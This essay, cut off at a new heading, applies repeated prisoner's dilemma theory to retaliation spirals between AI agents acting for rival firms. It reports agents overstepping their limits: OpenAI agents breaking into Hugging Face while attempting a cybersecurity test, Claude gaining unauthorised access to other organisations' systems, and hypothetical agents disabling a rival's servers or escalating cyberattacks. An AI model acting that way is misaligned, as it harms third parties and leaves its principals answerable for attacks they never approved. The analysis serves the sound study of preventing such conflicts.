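# Preventing retaliation spirals among AI agents that act for rival principals

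## What a retaliation spiral is and how one error can start it

AI agents are software systems that pursue a goal over many steps and choose their own actions. Firms, governments and individuals use them to buy goods, write code, negotiate and defend computer networks. When rivals' agents operate in the same market or network, one can harm another, deliberately or by accident, and the harmed side may retaliate. A retaliation spiral is a series of harmful acts in which each side responds to the other's last act with equal or greater harm. Both sides can lose more than was at stake in the original dispute.

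Suppose two rival retailers, Alder and Birch, each let an AI agent buy stock through the same wholesale exchange. One night a faulty update makes Alder's agent repeat a stock query thousands of times a minute, which knocks out Birch's ordering system for forty minutes during a sale. Birch's agent finds Alder's address in its logs, infers an attack, and floods Alder's system for forty minutes in return. Alder's agent has not noticed its own fault, so it treats the flood as an unprovoked attack by a competitor and retaliates. By morning both firms have lost a night's orders because of one faulty update.

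Alder and Birch are the principals here. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) uses "principal" for the person, group or other entity on whose behalf an agent acts, and tends to reserve "agent" for more autonomous and goal-directed systems. In an essay for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, Boulanin, Blanchard and Lopes da Silva write that such agents can deal with digital services, physical infrastructure and other agents for long periods without human intervention. Retaliation is a harmful act in response to a real or supposed harm. Flooding Alder back was retaliation, whereas blocking the flood of queries would have been purely defensive. Blocking all of Alder's traffic, including legitimate orders, would fall somewhere in between.

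Hammond and colleagues distinguish three ways in which groups of agents fail. In miscoordination, the agents share a goal but fail to work together. In one experiment in the survey, one language model was trained on American rules for making way for emergency vehicles (pull right) and another on Indian rules (pull left). Together they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. In conflict, agents with different goals reach an outcome that could have been better for at least one of them without being worse for the others. Collusion is cooperation that the rest of society does not want, such as price-fixing.

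A spiral between Alder and Birch is a form of conflict, not miscoordination. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to fade as AI systems get better at communicating, but they don't expect the same of conflict, because the clash of interests remains and more capable agents may pursue it harder. Peace between rivals can also turn into collusion. A price war hurts two sellers but benefits their customers, and when German petrol stations adopted pricing algorithms, margins in markets with two competitors rose by 28%. The spirals worth preventing are therefore those of sabotage, blockage and attack, not hard competition on price.

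### The repeated prisoner's dilemma and the echo of an error

Game theorists study such situations with the prisoner's dilemma. Each side chooses, without knowing the other's choice, to cooperate (here, to leave the rival's system alone) or to defect (to disrupt it and pick up the customers who leave). The usual payoffs, with Alder's points first, are these:

| | Birch cooperates | Birch defects |
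|---|---|---|
| **Alder cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Alder defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the two play only once, each scores more by defecting, whatever the other does: 5 points instead of 3 if the other cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. But if both defect, they get 1 point each, when they could have got 3 each by cooperating. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, they play the same game many times, so each can reward or punish the other's earlier moves. The best-known way to do this is tit-for-tat, which means cooperating first and then copying the other side's last move. Anatol Rapoport entered it in two computer tournaments around 1980, and it won both, although it was the simplest program in each.

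Tit-for-tat is effective because it gives the other player an incentive to cooperate. Suppose each move counts 90% as much as the one before it, because the future is uncertain or less valued. A player who always cooperates with tit-for-tat then gets 3 + 2.7 + 2.43 and so on, for a total of 30 points. A player who always defects gets 5 on the first move and 1 on every later move, which adds up to 14 with the same discounting.

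All this assumes that nobody makes a mistake. Let both agents play tit-for-tat, and let Alder's agent defect by accident on the third move:

| Move | Alder | Birch | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cooperates | cooperates | 3, 3 |
| 2 | cooperates | cooperates | 3, 3 |
| 3 | defects (error) | cooperates | 5, 0 |
| 4 | cooperates | defects | 0, 5 |
| 5 | defects | cooperates | 5, 0 |
| 6 | cooperates | defects | 0, 5 |

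On move 4, Birch copies Alder's accidental defection, while Alder copies Birch's cooperation. On move 5 they swap roles, and they keep alternating indefinitely. Each side now averages 2.5 points a move instead of 3, although both follow a rule that never calls for defecting first.

The pattern continues until a second error, which can either restore cooperation or lead to constant mutual defection. If Alder cooperates by mistake on move 7, when it was due to defect, both sides are cooperating again and keep doing so. If Birch defects by mistake on that move, both sides keep defecting and earn 1 point each per move until a third error. Something similar to the second case happened in the first tournament. Tit-for-tat played a program that followed the same rule, except that it defected after one in ten of its opponent's cooperative moves. An unprovoked defection on move 6 started the alternation,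 another on move 25 turned it into unbroken mutual defection, and the 200-move match ended 236 to 241. Steady cooperation would have given each about 600 points.

In an echo, each retaliation is the same size as the harm it answers, while in escalation each is larger. The response ratio, which is the size of a retaliation divided by the size of the harm it answers, distinguishes the two. At a ratio of 1, a forty-minute outage leads to more forty-minute outages for as long as the quarrel lasts. At 1.3, the tenth retaliation is almost fourteen times the original harm, or more than nine hours. At 0.9, the tenth is about a third of the original, and the total harm never exceeds ten times the first outage. Escalation can also start without an error. The SIPRI essay describes a hypothetical case in which two states have cyber agents. One agent learns that more aggressive attacks get through defences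 faster, and the other learns that striking back protects its network better than waiting. Eventually both launch attacks with real-world consequences.

### Three kinds of error

The accident on move 3 was an execution error, meaning that an agent does something other than what it intended. Alder's runaway query is an example. Researchers usually model such accidents in the repeated game as "noise". In *Is it Accidental or Intentional?*, Au and Nau define the noise level as the small probability that a player carries out the opposite of the move it chose. As the title suggests, they would have a player work out whether a defection was accidental or intentional before responding to it.

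In a perception error, Alder's agent behaves properly but Birch's agent misreads what it did, for instance by taking a burst of ordinary orders for an attack. Birch then defects, Alder copies, and the alternation starts, as in the table above with the names exchanged. The two kinds of error differ in who can discover the mistake. After an execution error, the evidence is in the offender's own records, so the offender can admit the fault and accept punishment without retaliating. After a perception error, Alder's agent has no fault to admit. As far as it can tell, Birch struck first, and an apology for something it never did would be insincere or confused. *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Wu and Axelrod, 1995) compares generous strategies, which let some offences pass, with contrite ones, which accept punishment for the player's own errors. Contrition is less useful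 to Alder's agent here because it made no error.

In misattribution, the harm is real but the victim blames the wrong party. Suppose a third retailer's agent floods Birch with traffic from a rented server that Alder also uses. Birch retaliates against Alder, which did nothing. Alder takes this for aggression and retaliates in turn, while the culprit is not part of the conflict. Birch needs to know who sent the traffic, and better knowledge of Alder's intentions would not help it much.

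A case from July 2026 illustrates how long it can take to identify who is behind an attack. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described a break-in at the company, a platform for sharing AI models, by an autonomous agent system that had carried out many thousands of actions. Hugging Face did not yet know which language model the system used. It published the disclosure on 16 July, and OpenAI announced on 21 July that the agents were its own (Willison, 2026, *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*). OpenAI said the agents' actions were an unintended result of models trying to solve a cybersecurity test, and the two companies worked together on the cleanup. If a defensive agent had been ordered to retaliate against the likeliest suspect, it could have attacked the wrong party during those five or more days.

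### Why AI agents might differ from people

Most of what scholars know about feuds comes from studying people. AI agents differ from people in several ways that could matter, and some of these differences might well make peace more likely, but experiments are needed to find out how much each one matters.

The obvious difference between AI agents and feuding families is speed. The Hugging Face intruders took thousands of actions over a weekend, and two agents working at that pace could retaliate against each other many times before anyone read the first alert. If speed is what makes spirals dangerous, a forced delay before each response should shorten them. But a fast agent can also ask its rival for an explanation within a second, which feuding families could not do.

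Rivals may also be running the same model. Hammond and colleagues point out that software is easy to duplicate, so developers can spread the huge cost of training one system over millions of copies. If that model tends to retaliate against suspected attacks, both sides will retaliate and neither will stop the spiral. But an agent that knows its opponent is a near-copy may hold back because it reasons that the copy will make the same choice. If so, pairs of identical models should behave differently from mixed pairs. Mixed pairs are harder to study, since the SIPRI essay found no framework that requires or enables AI companies to test their agents against one another's.

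Reciprocity depends on meeting the same player again, but agents can easily change identity. The system that broke into Hugging Face worked through many short-lived sandboxes, temporary computing environments that leave little to recognise later. If the weight of each next move in the game above falls from 90% to 30%, because the other side will probably be gone or using another name, cooperating with tit-for-tat is worth 4.3 points and always defecting 5.4. The threat of punishment then no longer deters defection. It is unclear how often commercial agents would behave like this, since a retailer's purchasing agent, for example, has accounts, contracts and a delivery address by which others could recognise it.

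Principals may not learn of a harm in time to prevent a spiral. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, searched roughly 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and on 30 July 2026 described three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Staff discovered a fourth incident, from January, only after finding more transcripts in August. A principal that learns of a harm seven months later is too late to apologise or call off retaliation. Even attentive principals leave many decisions to their agents. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 coding sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. In a typical session, people made most of the decisions about what to do, while the agent made most of the decisions about how to do it.

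Retaliation could easily arise from how an agent carries out its instructions. An agent told to keep the ordering system running no matter what may see disabling a rival's server as a technical step towards that goal. A human employee would probably guess that the boss did not mean this. Whether agents take instructions so literally also needs testing, though Claude agents with conflicting tasks have already come into conflict over a single codebase.

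### Where to interrupt a spiral

Agents that never retaliate would work perfectly against honest rivals who sometimes make mistakes, but they give any other rival a reason to defect. With each move again weighted at 90% of the last, a rival who always defects against an unconditional cooperator collects 50 points, compared with 30 for cooperating, and the cooperator gets nothing. Some players look for opponents they can exploit this way. One program in the second tournament tested its opponent by defecting on the first move. If the opponent ever retaliated, the program made up for the defection by cooperating and played tit-for-tat from then on; otherwise, it soon settled into defecting every other move. An agent can safely give up retaliation altogether only where somebody else, a court or the operator of the exchange, reliably penalises the offender. Elsewhere, agents must still be able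 to retaliate, and the practical problem is how to keep the retaliation from continuing indefinitely.

There are several ways to stop a spiral. Before retaliating, Birch's agent can wait, check its logs or ask Alder's agent what happened. It can also let a single outage pass, which is leniency, or not retaliating for a first apparent offence. If it does retaliate, it can limit its response to keep the response ratio below 1. Once retaliation has begun, either agent can forgive, which means going back to cooperation after an offence or after punishing one. In the table above, Alder could forgive on move 5 by cooperating instead of defecting as tit-for-tat requires. It would earn 3 points instead of 5 on that move but 3 instead of 0 on the next, leaving it one point ahead after two moves. A third party can help at any stage, either as a go-between, who carries messages and proposes terms but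 cannot impose them, or as an arbitrator, whose decision both sides have agreed to accept.

Restitution is a transfer or repair by which the party that did harm compensates the victim, in part or in full. Birch lost 3 points on move 3, and Alder gained 2. If Alder transfers the full 3 points to Birch and Birch then keeps cooperating, Alder ends that move one point below what steady cooperation would have given it. By move 10, Alder has more points than it would have had under the echo, and it stays ahead. This calculation assumes that Alder caused the outage. If the third retailer did, Alder is compensating Birch for harm it didn't cause, and the third retailer's agent is free to flood Birch again.

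## Game theory: how much forgiveness noise requires

The echo between Alder's and Birch's agents started with one accidental defection. Agents that keep making mistakes, however rarely, end up worse off than agents that make only one. *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment* (Molander, 1985) showed that tit-for-tat's performance collapses "at arbitrarily low noise levels". In the long run, two tit-for-tat players average 2.25 points a move instead of 3, whether they err once in a hundred moves or once in a million.

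Each agent plays the opposite of its intended move with a small probability e. Alder's current move copies Birch's last one, which copied Alder's move before that, and so on back to the start. Each copy in this chain flips the move with probability e, so after n copies the chance of a cooperative move is ½ + ½(1 − 2e)ⁿ, which falls towards one half as n grows. Birch's current move comes from a second chain that shares no moves with the first, so the two agents' current moves are independent, and in the long run each of the four outcomes occurs a quarter of the time. The average payoff is (3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4 = 2.25, the same as if both agents chose their moves by tossing coins.

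A lower error rate only postpones the decline in cooperation. With 1% errors, the chance of cooperation falls to three quarters after about 34 moves, and with 0.1% errors, after about 346. Agents that take thousands of actions in a weekend would pass both points. Perception errors do the same damage, because an agent that misreads the other's move gives the opposite reply, just as it does when it misplays.

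### Forgiving at random

Molander proposed some unconditional generosity as a remedy, which he found a player could offer without exposing itself to exploitation. In the version that Nowak and Sigmund studied in 1992, generous tit-for-tat always cooperates after cooperation and cooperates with probability g after a defection. The philosopher Patrick Grim summarises their result as showing that generous rather than strict tit-for-tat eventually wins in an evolving population with random errors. The rule uses only the last move, so it treats a first offence the same as a tenth, and its generosity covers both leniency and forgiveness.

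Axelrod-Python's *Overview of strategies*, the documentation of an open-source library for these games, gives the formula for g. Write T for the payoff from defecting against a cooperator (5), R for mutual cooperation (3), P for mutual defection (1) and S for cooperating against a defector (0). Then

g = min{1 − (T − R)/(R − S), (R − P)/(T − P)}.

With these payoffs the two terms are 1/3 and 1/2, so g is 1/3. Each term is the value of g at which one kind of cheating earns the same average score as cooperating. A rival that always defects gets 5 when generous tit-for-tat forgives and 1 when it doesn't, for an average of 1 + 4g points a move. At g = 1/3 that average is 7/3, less than the 3 it would get by cooperating, and it reaches 3 only at g = 1/2. A rival that alternates between defecting and cooperating is harder to deter. It gets 5 each time it defects, and when it cooperates on the next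 move, it gets 3 with probability g and 0 otherwise. Its average, (5 + 3g)/2, reaches 3 at g = 1/3.

The same kind of calculation shows how much forgiveness is worth. The second column below gives the long-run average score for two generous players who err on 1% of their moves. The other two columns give a cheat's score against a generous player when neither makes errors.

| Forgiveness rate g | Two generous players | Constant defector | Alternating defector |
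|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.25 | 1.00 | 2.50 |
| 10% | 2.91 | 1.40 | 2.65 |
| 33% | 2.97 | 2.33 | 3.00 |
| 50% | 2.98 | 3.00 | 3.25 |
| 100% | 2.99 | 5.00 | 4.00 |

At this error rate, forgiving one defection in ten recovers 0.66 of the 0.75 points lost to noise. Raising forgiveness from 10% to a third adds only 0.06 and makes cheating much more attractive. The extra forgiveness helps more when errors are more frequent. With 5% errors, the average score is 2.67 at g = 10% and 2.86 at a third, a gain about three times as large, but the limit that cheats place on forgiveness stays the same.

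Impatience lowers that limit. Suppose each move again counts 90% as much as the one before. A single defection gains 2 points at once and loses 3 on the next move unless the victim forgives it, so defecting is a net loss only if g is below about 26%. If each move counts less than two thirds as much as the last, no rate of forgiveness is safe, because even strict tit-for-tat fails to deter defection.

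Random forgiveness is harder to exploit than forgiveness on a fixed schedule. Tit-for-two-tats retaliates only after two defections in a row, so a rival that defects on every other move collects 5 and 3 points in turn and never faces retaliation. According to *Combination with anti-tit-for-tat remedies problems of tit-for-tat* (2016), generous tit-for-tat avoids this problem because it forgives at random. Rivals can also exploit forgiveness when they are only guessing that it will come. In a noisy game that Axelrod staged at a conference in 1988, an American analyst defected on purpose, expecting her Soviet opponent to take it for an error, and won 25 points to 15.

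How much a player can safely forgive also depends on how much it gains from cooperation. *Forgiver triumphs in alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* (2013) studies a version of the game where players take turns instead of moving at the same time. Noise makes forgiveness essential in this version, but defectors exploit forgiveness when cooperation brings too little benefit, and forgiveness also fails where exploiters already dominate the population. Two retailers that each gain a great deal from a working exchange can forgive more than two that barely need it.

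### Contrition and who started it

Generous strategies forgive accidental and deliberate defections alike. Contrite tit-for-tat, which Robert Sugden proposed in 1986 and Robert Boyd analysed soon after, distinguishes between them by tracking which player is in the wrong. *Equal Pay for all Prisoners / The Logic of Contrition* (Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund, 1997) defines the strategy using each player's standing, which is either good or bad. A player is in good standing if it cooperated on the last move, or if it defected with provocation, meaning that it was in good standing at the time and the other player was not. Any other defection puts it in bad standing. Contrite tit-for-tat cooperates unless it is in good standing and the other player is in bad standing.

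If Alder's agent defects by accident on move 2, two contrite players recover like this:

| Move | Alder | Alder's standing | Birch | Birch's standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cooperates | good | cooperates | good |
| 2 | defects (error) | bad | cooperates | good |
| 3 | cooperates | good | defects | good |
| 4 | cooperates | good | cooperates | good |

Birch retaliates once without losing its good standing, and Alder accepts the punishment without retaliating. Because of the accident, each side earns a total of 5 points over moves 2 and 3 instead of 6.

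A perception error has a different result. Now Alder cooperates on move 2, but Birch reads the move as a defection. From then on the two agents keep different accounts of who is in the wrong:

| Move | Alder | Birch | Birch's account | Alder's account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | cooperates (Birch sees a defection) | cooperates | Alder in bad standing | both good |
| 3 | cooperates | defects | both good | Birch in bad standing |
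| 4 | defects | cooperates | Alder in bad standing | both good |
| 5 | cooperates | defects | both good | Birch in bad standing |

Birch regards its defection on move 3 as justified punishment, but Alder regards it as an unprovoked attack. Each then punishes the other for punishing, and the average drops to 2.5 points, the same as in the echo of strict tit-for-tat. Neither agent can find its mistake by checking its own conduct, but they could find it by comparing records. If both took each other's standing from a log kept by the wholesale exchange, their accounts could not differ.

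Such a log would have to go back to the start of the quarrel. Boerlijst and colleagues point out that no fixed number of remembered moves is enough to work out standing. In a run of alternating defections, only the player that started it is in bad standing, and once the first defection drops out of memory, the two sides look the same. An agent that keeps its logs for thirty days could not apply contrite tit-for-tat to a quarrel that has lasted longer. The 2016 paper on anti-tit-for-tat offers a way around this by combining tit-for-tat with a rule that plays the opposite of the other side's last move. The result is a simple deterministic strategy that corrects errors and resists repeated exploitation. But the paper too assumes that players make only execution errors and see each other's moves correctly.

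When errors are of that kind, contrition does very well against competing strategies. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if, once a whole population uses it, no rare alternative does better. Boyd's *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game* proved that the constant possibility of mistakes can make a fixed strategy stable in this sense if it is the best reply to itself after every possible history. Contrite tit-for-tat meets this condition. Boerlijst and colleagues simulated a hundred populations that began with only constant defectors, with an execution error on one move in a thousand and new strategies appearing at random. Contrite tit-for-tat or close relatives of it took over in 79 of the hundred when defecting against a cooperator earned 5.5 points, and in 71 when it earned 3.5.

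### Win-stay, lose-shift

A third rule needs neither forgiveness nor standing. Win-stay, lose-shift, also called Pavlov, repeats its last move if that earned 5 or 3 points and changes it if it earned 1 or 0, so it cooperates whenever both players made the same move last time. *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift that outperforms tit-for-tat* (Nowak and Sigmund, 1993) drew attention to the rule, which did unexpectedly well in evolving populations. After an accidental defection, two such players both defect once and then both return to cooperation. They recover just as quickly from a perception error, because neither keeps a record of standing that could be wrong.

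It is weak against a deliberate defector. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a rival that keeps defecting gets 5 points on one move and 1 on the next, when both sides defect. The total of 6 equals two moves of mutual cooperation, but the 5 comes first, so a rival that values earlier points even slightly more than later ones does best by always defecting.

Boerlijst and colleagues repair this with a variant called prudent Pavlov, which returns to cooperation only after two rounds of mutual defection. A defection now brings 5 + 1 + 1 = 7 points over three moves, compared with 9 for cooperating. Defecting is no longer worthwhile once each move counts at least 62% as much as the one before. The variant recovers from both execution and perception errors, but each accident loses the pair nine points in total, compared with two for contrite players. It also exploits unconditional cooperators.

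### The noisy tournaments

Each of these rules does well against copies of itself. Wu and Axelrod tested them against a mix of other strategies (reprinted in Axelrod's *The Complexity of Cooperation*). They took the 63 programs from the second of the two tournaments that tit-for-tat had won, made 1% of moves come out wrong, and ran matches averaging 151 moves. Generous tit-for-tat with g = 10% scored higher than all 63. The contrite version scored higher than all but five. Win-stay, lose-shift scored lower than 55 of them, and still lower than 48 with 10% generosity added.

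Whether generous or contrite tit-for-tat did better depended on the error rate and the other strategies in the population. Wu and Axelrod varied the error rate from 0.1% to 10% and found generous tit-for-tat slightly ahead at the lower rates and contrite tit-for-tat slightly ahead above 1%. They then let successful strategies multiply and unsuccessful ones die out. Generous tit-for-tat did well early on but then declined. Contrite tit-for-tat led by the thousandth generation and made up 97% of the population by the two-thousandth. Both forms of win-stay, lose-shift had shrunk to less than one part in a million within a hundred generations.

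Generosity can end an echo whoever began it, whereas a contrite player can only make up for its own mistakes. If a contrite agent meets a strict tit-for-tat player that defects by accident, the echo continues until another error stops it. This limitation put contrite players at a disadvantage among programs not designed for noise. Once most of the surviving programs could correct their own mistakes, the limitation no longer mattered, and generosity became a needless concession. For firms deploying agents today, this suggests forgiving at random while the quality of rivals' agents is unknown, and moving towards contrition if a common standard takes hold.

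In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) got the original code running again and repeated the tournament 25,000 times. Without noise, tit-for-tat still won 63% of the runs. With 1% noise, the average cooperation rate fell from 75% to 65% and tit-for-tat lost its lead. The new winner cooperated on 61% of its moves, slightly below average, while tit-for-tat cooperated on 70%.

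The mix of programs in the noisy rerun explains much of this apparent evidence against forgiveness. The rerun contained only the 63 original programs, and Knight and colleagues remark that many entrants would probably have built in some error correction or forgiveness had they expected errors. Some of those programs are easy to exploit, and a tournament rewards points taken from them just as much as points earned through lasting cooperation. For two rivals that meet every day, how a rule does against a sensible opponent matters more. One of the original entries, by Otto Borufsen, already had ways to escape both alternating defections and mutual defection, and it checked every 25 moves whether its opponent was worth cooperating with. It outranked tit-for-tat under noise, and it did best of the original entries in a larger tournament of 272 programs without noise.

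### When retaliation grows or shrinks

In the games so far, every defection is the same size. Outages, price cuts and blocked accounts vary in severity, so whether a quarrel dies out depends on the response ratio, the size of each retaliation relative to the harm it answers. After ten retaliations at a ratio of 1.2, the latest harm is about 6.2 times the first, while at 0.8 it is about a tenth.

The two sides need not use the same ratio. If Alder returns *a* times the harm it suffers and Birch returns *b* times, one retaliation by each side multiplies the harm by *ab*. The quarrel shrinks if *ab* is below one and grows if it is above one. One side's restraint can therefore offset the other's aggression. If Alder's ratio is 1.5, Birch can still end the quarrel with any ratio below two thirds.

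Suppose Alder answers each harm with a times as much harm, and Birch with b times as much. When ab is below 1, the total harm depends heavily on how far below it is. If Alder causes the first outage, the total harm on both sides is (1 + b)/(1 − ab) times that outage. With a at 1.5, the total is 16 times the original harm if b is 0.6, and 3.5 times if b is 0.4.

Generous tit-for-tat retaliates in full with probability 1 − g and otherwise not at all, so its average response ratio is 1 − g. Strict tit-for-tat has a ratio of one, on the boundary between growth and decay. Axelrod suggested in 1984 that a response should be somewhat smaller than the provocation. An agent can achieve this by retaliating less often or less severely, and if the average ratio is the same, the echo fades at the same rate on average. Retaliating less severely penalizes the rival every time, but it requires somebody to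 measure the harm. If both agents aim for a ratio of one but overestimate their own losses by a quarter, each really responds at 1.25 and the quarrel grows. To be safe against an overestimate of that size, they would have to aim below 0.8.

Deterrence sets a lower limit on the ratio. In the game with 90% weighting, a defection gains 2 points, and full retaliation on the next move takes 3 from the offender, which counts as 2.7 at the time of the offence. Retaliation therefore deters if the ratio is at least 0.74 (2 divided by 2.7), which leaves a usable range between 0.74 and 1. If Birch notices only half of the harms that Alder does to it, the minimum doubles to 1.48. No ratio can then both deter and avoid escalation, so two agents that each retaliate hard enough to deter will escalate after the first accident.

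A retaliation spiral ends if the punished party doesn't retaliate. The product rule applies only when each side treats a punishment as a new offence. Two contrite players don't, so one of them could punish at twice the original harm and the quarrel would still end there. The rule called Gradual partly achieves this without using standing. Axelrod-Python describes it as answering the other side's nth defection with n defections, then cooperating for two moves whatever the other side does. If two such players suffer an accident, the victim retaliates once and the offender retaliates for that, but the victim doesn't respond because it is committed to its two cooperative moves. An early version of Gradual came ninth among the 272 programs in the large tournament without noise, even though its punishments grow longer with every offence.

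### Punishments with a fixed end

Economists studying cartels faced the same difficulty. In a model that Edward Green and Robert Porter published in 1984, firms agree to restrict output but cannot see one another's production. They see only the market price, which falls both when a firm cheats and when demand is weak. The firms restrict output until the price drops below an agreed trigger, compete for a fixed number of periods, then restrict output again. They don't need to know why the price fell or decide when to forgive, because they agreed in advance how long the punishment would last.

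A small example with Alder and Birch shows the benefit of punishing for a fixed length of time. Suppose the exchange runs an alarm that both agents can see. It goes off on 80% of the moves on which somebody defects and on 5% of the moves on which nobody does. After an alarm, both agents defect for a set number of moves and then resume cooperation. If each move counts for 90% as much as the one before, a one-move punishment is too short to deter defection, but a two-move punishment is enough and gives each side an average of 2.84 points a move. If both agents instead defected forever after the first alarm, the average would be 2.38. A less reliable alarm requires longer punishments. If it catches only 30% of defections, the punishment must last eight moves, and the average falls to 2.59.

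When the plan in Green and Porter's model works, nobody defects, so every alarm is false and both agents know it. They must still carry out the punishment, because if they excused the alarms they believed to be false, they would excuse all of them, and defection would go unpunished. They can forgive only by making the punishment no longer than deterrence requires.

Limited punishment also has an advantage in other games. *Cooperation, Retaliation and Forgiveness in Revision Games* (2021) studies games in which players prepare their moves in advance and get occasional chances to revise them before a deadline. Earlier work on these games relied on a strategy that never forgives, so one mistake ended cooperation until the deadline. Limited retaliation gave players higher payoffs when they made mistakes, and the advantage grew as mistakes became more common.

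### What the folk theorems guarantee

The general results on which such plans rest are known as folk theorems, because game theorists knew the first of them long before anyone published it. The basic version holds that in an endlessly repeated game, any feasible pair of average payoffs in which each player gets more than it can secure alone is the outcome of some Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither player gains by leaving. In the prisoner's dilemma each can secure 1 point by defecting, so steady cooperation at 3 points each qualifies. Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Eric Maskin extended the result in 1994 to public monitoring, where the players see a shared but noisy signal such as the alarm above. Patient players can come as close as they like to full cooperation, as long as the signals differ enough statistically between one player's defection and another's. (What happens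 when they don't is the problem of the unknown culprit.)

These theorems prove that a peaceful equilibrium exists, but not that the players will find it, and constant mutual defection is also an equilibrium. Testing which strategies survive evolution can narrow the possibilities. *The Evolutionary Robustness of Forgiveness and Cooperation* (Dal Bó and Pujals, 2012) does this for patient players who make small mistakes, but it also cites earlier proofs that many different strategies can be evolutionarily stable when players make errors. Two firms that train their agents separately could easily end up with agents that are peaceful with copies of themselves but clash with each other.

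Private monitoring, where each agent sees only its own signal, is harder still. Alder's and Birch's agents are in this position when each reads only its own logs. If Birch's agent gets an alarm that Alder's cannot see, and believes that Alder's is following the peaceful plan, it should conclude that the alarm was false and that Alder's agent expects cooperation to continue. Retaliating would look like an unprovoked attack and start a conflict, so Birch's agent would rather not retaliate. But if it never retaliates, Alder's agent can defect without risk. This problem does not arise under public monitoring, because both agents see the alarm and know that a punishment is due.

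One solution is to make the other side's beliefs irrelevant. Boerlijst and colleagues describe strategies called equalizers, which give every opponent the same long-run payoff whatever it does. With the usual payoffs, one equalizer always cooperates after mutual cooperation or its own one-sided defection, cooperates with probability 1/3 after being exploited, and cooperates with probability 2/3 after mutual defection. Every opponent averages 3 points against it, including one that always defects. Two players using such strategies are in equilibrium and don't need to agree on what happened. The equilibrium is fragile, however, because neither player gains anything by cooperating rather than defecting.

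In 2022 Takuo Sugaya proved a folk theorem for private monitoring under broad conditions and without communication between players, using strategies far more elaborate than any in the tournaments. *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games* (2023), by Sugaya and Alexander Wolitzky, gives an upper bound on the strength of players' incentives in terms of their patience, the precision of the monitoring and the variability of their payoffs. The bound applies to both public and private monitoring. Even very patient players cannot sustain cooperation if monitoring is bad enough. This matters for fast agents, which lose almost nothing by waiting one more move but also learn very little from a single second of log data.

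Sugaya and Wolitzky also studied large populations in which players meet at random and cannot recognise one another. In *A Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel* (2020), they proved that if some players may be committed to always defecting, and nobody knows exactly how many, almost everyone in a repeated prisoner's dilemma defects almost all the time. An exchange where agents can freely change their names is close to these conditions.

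### The price of an apology

During the First World War, a German salvo broke an informal truce between a British unit and the Saxons opposite. A German soldier climbed onto the parapet and shouted that his side was very sorry and hoped no one was hurt, and that the Prussian artillery was to blame. Axelrod, who retells the story in *The Complexity of Cooperation*, takes the apology as a sign of moral regret and not just an attempt to avoid retaliation. The British had more reason to believe the soldier because he risked being shot to apologize.

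In a 2013 evolutionary model by The Anh Han, Luís Moniz Pereira, Francisco Santos and Tom Lenaerts, players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma could follow a defection with an apology that reduced their own payoff. Some players apologised for mistakes, while others defected on purpose and routinely apologised. Apology supported cooperation only when it reduced the payoff enough to make deliberate defection followed by apology unprofitable. Players that had made an agreement beforehand evolved to give up much more payoff when apologising than those that had not, which helped them expose partners who had entered the agreement in bad faith.

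In 2015, Luis Martinez-Vaquero, Han, Pereira and Lenaerts studied long-running agreements. When players could not apologize, the strategies that evolved took revenge for a broken agreement by defecting for the rest of the relationship. When costly apology and forgiveness were available, agreements survived even frequent mistakes if apologies were above a threshold of sincerity, and cooperation rose.

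The payoffs used here show where such a threshold lies. Suppose the offender pays the victim x points after each defection, in exchange for continued cooperation. A cheat that defects on every move and always apologises earns 5 − x per move, so x must be more than 2 for cheating to earn less than cooperating. There is also an upper limit, because an honest agent that has made a mistake could instead submit to a single retaliation, as a contrite player does. It would lose 3 points one move later, worth 2.7 now, so it won't pay more than 2.7 to avoid retaliation. The victim would gain 2 points from retaliating, worth 1.8 now. An apology between 2 and 2.7 points therefore deters cheating and leaves both agents better off than retaliation would.

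Full restitution of the victim's loss would be 3 points, slightly outside this range. An offender that expects one proportionate retaliation would rather suffer it than compensate the victim in full. If it expects the endless retaliation of tit-for-tat, it should be willing to give up as much as 5.7 points. Partial restitution thus looks easier to sustain between moderate rivals, while full restitution depends on the offender expecting worse retaliation or on someone who can enforce it.

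### Assumptions that real agents break

Nearly all of these results treat errors as independent, so that a mistake on one move does not change the chance of a mistake on the next. But a single software fault often causes a run of errors, as when Alder's faulty update produced thousands of queries in a row. A rule such as generous tit-for-tat would treat a fault lasting forty moves as forty separate defections and, at g = 10%, would retaliate about 36 times. A higher rate of forgiveness would help very little, because the same fault causes every offence. Birch would do better to wait and see whether the behaviour stops once Alder knows about it, an option the standard game does not include.

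The players in these models can only cooperate or defect. They cannot ask a question, block traffic without striking back, or hand the matter to someone else. They know the payoffs on both sides, whereas Birch can only guess what an hour's outage costs Alder. Most of the models have only two players, so the victim of a real defection always knows who did it.

The payoffs in the tournaments also stay the same from move to move. Players can still earn 3 points each for cooperating after any number of defections, which makes forgiveness worthwhile. After an attack that destroys a rival's customer records or puts it out of business, there is much less to gain from resuming cooperation. An agent that fears such an attack may strike first even if it understands how retaliation echoes, and the tolerable error rate for such actions is far below the 1% used in the tournaments.

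## Game theory: retaliating when the culprit is uncertain

With more than two players, the victim of an attack may not know whom to punish. In 1998 the US Department of Defense found intruders in its networks while it was preparing for possible military action in Iraq, and the traffic came from Abu Dhabi. Investigators first blamed Iraq, and the US sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi. The intruders turned out to be three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) uses this case and others to motivate a model of deterrence with several suspects.

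### A model with several suspects

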